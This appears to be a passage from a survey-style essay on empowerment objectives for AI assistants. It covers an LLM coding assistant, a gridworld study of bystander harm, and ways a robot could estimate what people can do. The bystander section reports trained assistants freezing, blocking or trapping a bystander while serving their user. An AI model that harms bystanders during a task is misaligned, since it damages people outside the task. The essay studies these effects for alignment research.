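*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies effective empowerment to language models. It describes a coding assistant meant to stop writing at points where the programmer's own choice has the most influence on what follows. Training required no human feedback. In tests with a programmer simulated by a language model, the method more than doubled the share of problems solved at the first attempt compared with the strongest alternative, using a fairly small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In a user study, real programmers preferred the assistant to a baseline. Neither result measures how well programmers could write the same code alone after using the assistant.

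### A user, a bystander and an assistant

All of these assistants serve the people whose empowerment they estimate. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) adds a bystander whom the assistant isn't told to help. The test worlds are five-by-five grids with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each take the shortest path to a goal and get a new goal when they reach it. The assistant can move boxes out of the user's way.

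The bystander's loss is

$$D_B=J_B(\pi_A^{\text{ref}})-J_B(\pi_A)$$

where $J_B$ is the discounted sum of the bystander's estimated empowerment over an episode, $\pi_A$ is the trained assistant's policy and $\pi_A^{\text{ref}}$ is a reference policy. The researchers used an assistant that acts at random as the reference. To estimate empowerment in one state, their program takes each of the bystander's possible actions in turn, simulates many futures of three steps, and records where the bystander ends up. It then calculates how much the first action reveals about the final square.

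They generated 100 layouts for each of four kinds of assistant. Each assistant was trained either to maximize the user's empowerment or to infer the user's goal and help with it. The table shows the share of layouts in which the bystander's loss was positive.

| What the assistant can do | Maximizes the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
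| push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The two objectives differed significantly only for the assistants that could move any box. The goal-inferring assistant with the freezing power froze the bystander whenever the bystander tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues suggested that this assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise that interfered with the user's goal. The other assistant's estimate of the user's empowerment already includes a bystander who moves at random, so it had less to gain from freezing anyone.

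In the layouts with the largest losses, the assistant harmed the bystander in different ways. An assistant that could push boxes but not pull them ended up standing on the bystander's goal for the rest of the episode. Another built a narrow gap out of boxes and stood in it. In a third layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the assistant did not move the box because the user never needed to go there.

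The reference policy determines whether the third case counts as a loss. The bystander is worse off with the trained assistant than with a random one, which sometimes moves the box by accident, but no worse off than with an assistant that does nothing. The choice of reference may also affect the last row of the table, since a random assistant that can freeze people will presumably do so sometimes, which makes the trained assistant look better.

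The estimate may also understate how much control the bystander loses, because everyone in the simulated futures, including the assistant, moves at random after the first action. Even if the trained assistant always blocks a doorway, it soon wanders off in the simulation. Its blocking therefore lowers the bystander's estimate only through the positions it has already taken up.

Yang and colleagues also tried an assistant that maximizes the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. An assistant working only for the user disempowered the bystander in 106 of 110 layouts with a key to collect. The joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest. Bystanders reached their goals more often, but users reached theirs less often. The joint objective also requires the assistant to know what actions each bystander can take,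 which is difficult when the bystanders are strangers in a corridor.

The experiment shows that, in the same layouts, the harm to a bystander can depend heavily on what the assistant is trying to do for the user. The rates of 27% to 96% don't estimate how often assistants will harm bystanders in offices or homes, because the program that generated the layouts started the user in a cramped spot with boxes beside it, and the simulated people never adapted to the assistant. Real people will complain or take another route if a robot stands in the doorway every morning.

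### Equal empowerment, different options

Yang and colleagues argued that empowerment can reveal losses that reachability misses, because a state may remain reachable only through other agents' efforts. This criticism is fair for measures that count what the AI could bring about, but it doesn't apply to the person's reachability measured with the AI idle, which counts only what the person could bring about alone.

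Empowerment has the opposite weakness, since it can stay the same when a person loses access to a goal. Suppose the four buttons on a wheelchair take its user to the kitchen, the bathroom, the bedroom and the front door. A robot then reprograms the front-door button to go to the broom cupboard. The buttons still lead to four different places, so the user's empowerment stays at 2 bits. But their reachability for the front door has fallen from 1 to 0, an average loss of 1/4 over the four original goals.

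Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) proved in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* that the difference can be arbitrarily large. In one of their examples, a person has three steps and four possible goals, and there is a board of seven switches unrelated to the goals. A robot can either let the switches work and block the goals, or freeze the switches and let the person reach the goals.

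If the switches work, the person can flip any one of the seven or change nothing at each of the three steps, which gives $8^3=512$ different histories and an empowerment of 9 bits. If the goals are open, the person can reach one of four goals at the first, second or third step, or none at all, which gives 13 histories and about 3.7 bits. A robot that maximizes the person's empowerment therefore gives them the switches, and they can't reach any of their goals. The robot makes the same choice if only final states are counted, because the switches then give 6 bits and the goals 2.3 bits.

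Myers and colleagues proved that effective empowerment guarantees people a certain average reward, but they assumed that people's possible rewards are spread evenly over all states. Under that assumption, someone is as likely to care about the seven switches as about anything else. Real goals are much fewer and coarser. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give the example that people care whether a room is clean, not where each particle of dust lies.

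In a second example, a person uses an interface with two goals and gets what they are trying for 90% of the time. If someone swaps the two outcomes and the person carries on as before, they never get what they want. The information between the person's goal and the outcome is 0.9 bits in both cases, because an onlooker who knew about the swap could still work out the goal from the outcome. Measures of information don't depend on which goal goes with which outcome, but that is what matters most to the person.

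Because those cases were constructed, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared the measures in 50,000 random situations with eight actions and five outcomes. Every outcome was a possible goal and the simulated person chose perfectly, conditions that favour agreement between the measures. The rank correlation between empowerment and a score that rises with goal-attainment power averaged 0.58, so in roughly one pair of situations out of five, the two measures ranked the situations in opposite order.

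Because empowerment ignores mistakes, it can also exceed a person's goal-attainment power. Heitzig and Potham proved that in a single choice where every outcome is a goal, their measure of goal-attainment power is at least as high as empowerment if the person is perfectly rational and the exponent on capabilities is 1. The result fails for people who make errors. For example, a panel of 200 buttons, each with a different result, gives a person 7.6 bits of empowerment, but if they press the intended button only 9% of the time, their power is about 4.2 bits.

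Goal-attainment power avoids these problems, but it requires someone to supply a behaviour model. Heitzig and Potham announced a companion paper on estimating their measures at scale and testing them. Published learning experiments have mostly estimated empowerment, which is easier to learn but matches a person's options less well.

### Options that leave no trace

The behaviour model is hard to learn because what people do doesn't determine what they can do. Suppose a house has four working doors, and the owner uses the front door 97% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time. Her empowerment is 2 bits, but her effective empowerment, calculated from what she does, is only 0.24 bits. If a robot bricks up the other three doors, she loses 2 bits, but an estimate based on her behaviour gives a loss of only 0.24 bits. If she has never used those three doors, the estimated loss is 0, even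 if one of them is the fire exit.

A robot can sometimes learn from the fact that a person has not done something. Suppose 70% of adults could reach a certain shelf, and a woman has taken nothing from it in 100 days. If she never wanted anything that was there, she would have left it alone whether or not she could reach it, so the probability that she can reach it is still 70%. Now suppose she wanted something from it on 2% of days and would have taken it if she could. The chance of 100 days without a single use is then $0.98^{100}\approx0.13$ if she can reach the shelf and 1 if she can't, and the probability that she can reach it falls to

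$$\frac{0.7\times0.13}{0.7\times0.13+0.3\times1}\approx0.24$$

The same record is consistent with both answers, and choosing between them depends on how often she wanted something, which the robot also did not observe.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues pointed out that capabilities are counterfactual, since they concern goals people may not hold, so they cannot be measured from records of use. They proposed using records to monitor how often people attain the goal they are pursuing and how many of the listed goals an average session satisfies, intended or not. From these two figures they derived a lower bound on how much the course of a session reveals about the person's goal. With four equally likely goals, a 90% success rate and no accidental successes, the bound is about 1.5 bits out of a possible 2.

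This bound can mislead as a measure of what people can still do, because it stays positive, at about 0.4 bits, even if users always miss the goal they pursue and reach one of the others instead. The success rate is more useful, but somebody has to label each session with the user's goal, and goals that nobody pursued during the period don't count towards it.

### Asking, testing and comparing with others

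If a robot can't learn about a person's unused ability by watching, it can ask. One question, whether about a cup or a fire exit, may settle what 100 days of observation did not. But "Can you reach that shelf?" is ambiguous. A neighbour who thinks it rude to stand on a chair may say no, and so may someone who assumes she isn't allowed to touch the shelf. It is better to specify the circumstances, as in "If you needed your inhaler from up there and nobody was home, could you get it?" People can also be wrong about their own abilities, particularly those they haven't used for years. And if the robot is penalized for taking options away, people have a reason to claim options they don't have, so that it will take more care around them.

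Watching the person try is more reliable. If the robot starts by treating every success rate as equally likely, three successes in three attempts raise its estimate from 1/2 to 4/5. To measure what the person can do alone, the robot has to test them without helping. Du and colleagues' players made real attempts, but always with a copilot. Tests also take time and can be dangerous. Nobody should have to break a window to show a robot that they could escape a fire, and a frail person who tries to climb on a chair may suffer the injury that the robot was supposed to help prevent. The results also go out of date, and the attempts are practice, so they can improve the skill they measure.

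A robot can estimate a person's abilities from data about other people, which requires nothing from the person. Heitzig and Potham expected that a robot could take its set of possible human goals from the representations of goals in large language models, which would mostly require statistical data and no information about the particular person. This is a sensible source for goals, because including a goal that a person will never have does little harm. An average is less useful for abilities. If 70% of adults can reach a shelf, putting a cup on it causes an expected loss of 0.3 for a random adult, but the actual loss is 0 for those who can reach it and 1 for those who can't. The average is often least accurate for people with the fewest alternatives, such as wheelchair users. Conditioning on something the robot can see, such as height, greatly improves estimates of whether a person can reach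 a shelf, but it hardly helps to estimate whether they know a password.

A robot can also start from its own abilities and imagine itself in the person's place, as Klassen and colleagues propose, but this fails wherever the two bodies differ. People face a similar difficulty when judging each other. In *Perceiving Affordances for Another Person's Actions* (1999), Stoffregen, Gorday and colleagues asked observers to judge the highest seat that a tall and a short person could sit on, and the observers' estimates reflected the difference between the two bodies. But the observer's own condition can also affect the estimate. In *Carrying the Height of the World on Your Ankles* (2008), Ramenzoni, Riley and colleagues found that observers gave lower estimates of how high someone else could jump when they wore ankle weights themselves. A designer who fills in a robot's model of its users by intuition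 may make the same kind of error, and a fit young engineer would tend to overestimate what users can do, which would hide their losses.

Population data can supply the starting probability, observation can adjust it, and questions or tests can settle the cases where the answer would change what the robot does. In many cases the answer wouldn't change the robot's choice, and in others it would help too little to justify asking. Suppose the high shelf earns the robot 0.1 more than the low one, the penalty is 1 if the person can't get the cup down, and the robot thinks there is a 30% chance that she can't. The high shelf is then worth $0.1-0.3=-0.2$ compared with the low one, so the robot should use the low shelf. If it knew the answer, it could use the high shelf in the 70% of cases where she can reach it, for an average gain of $0.7\times0.1=0.07$. If the annoyance of being asked would outweigh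 that 0.07, the robot should use the low shelf without asking.
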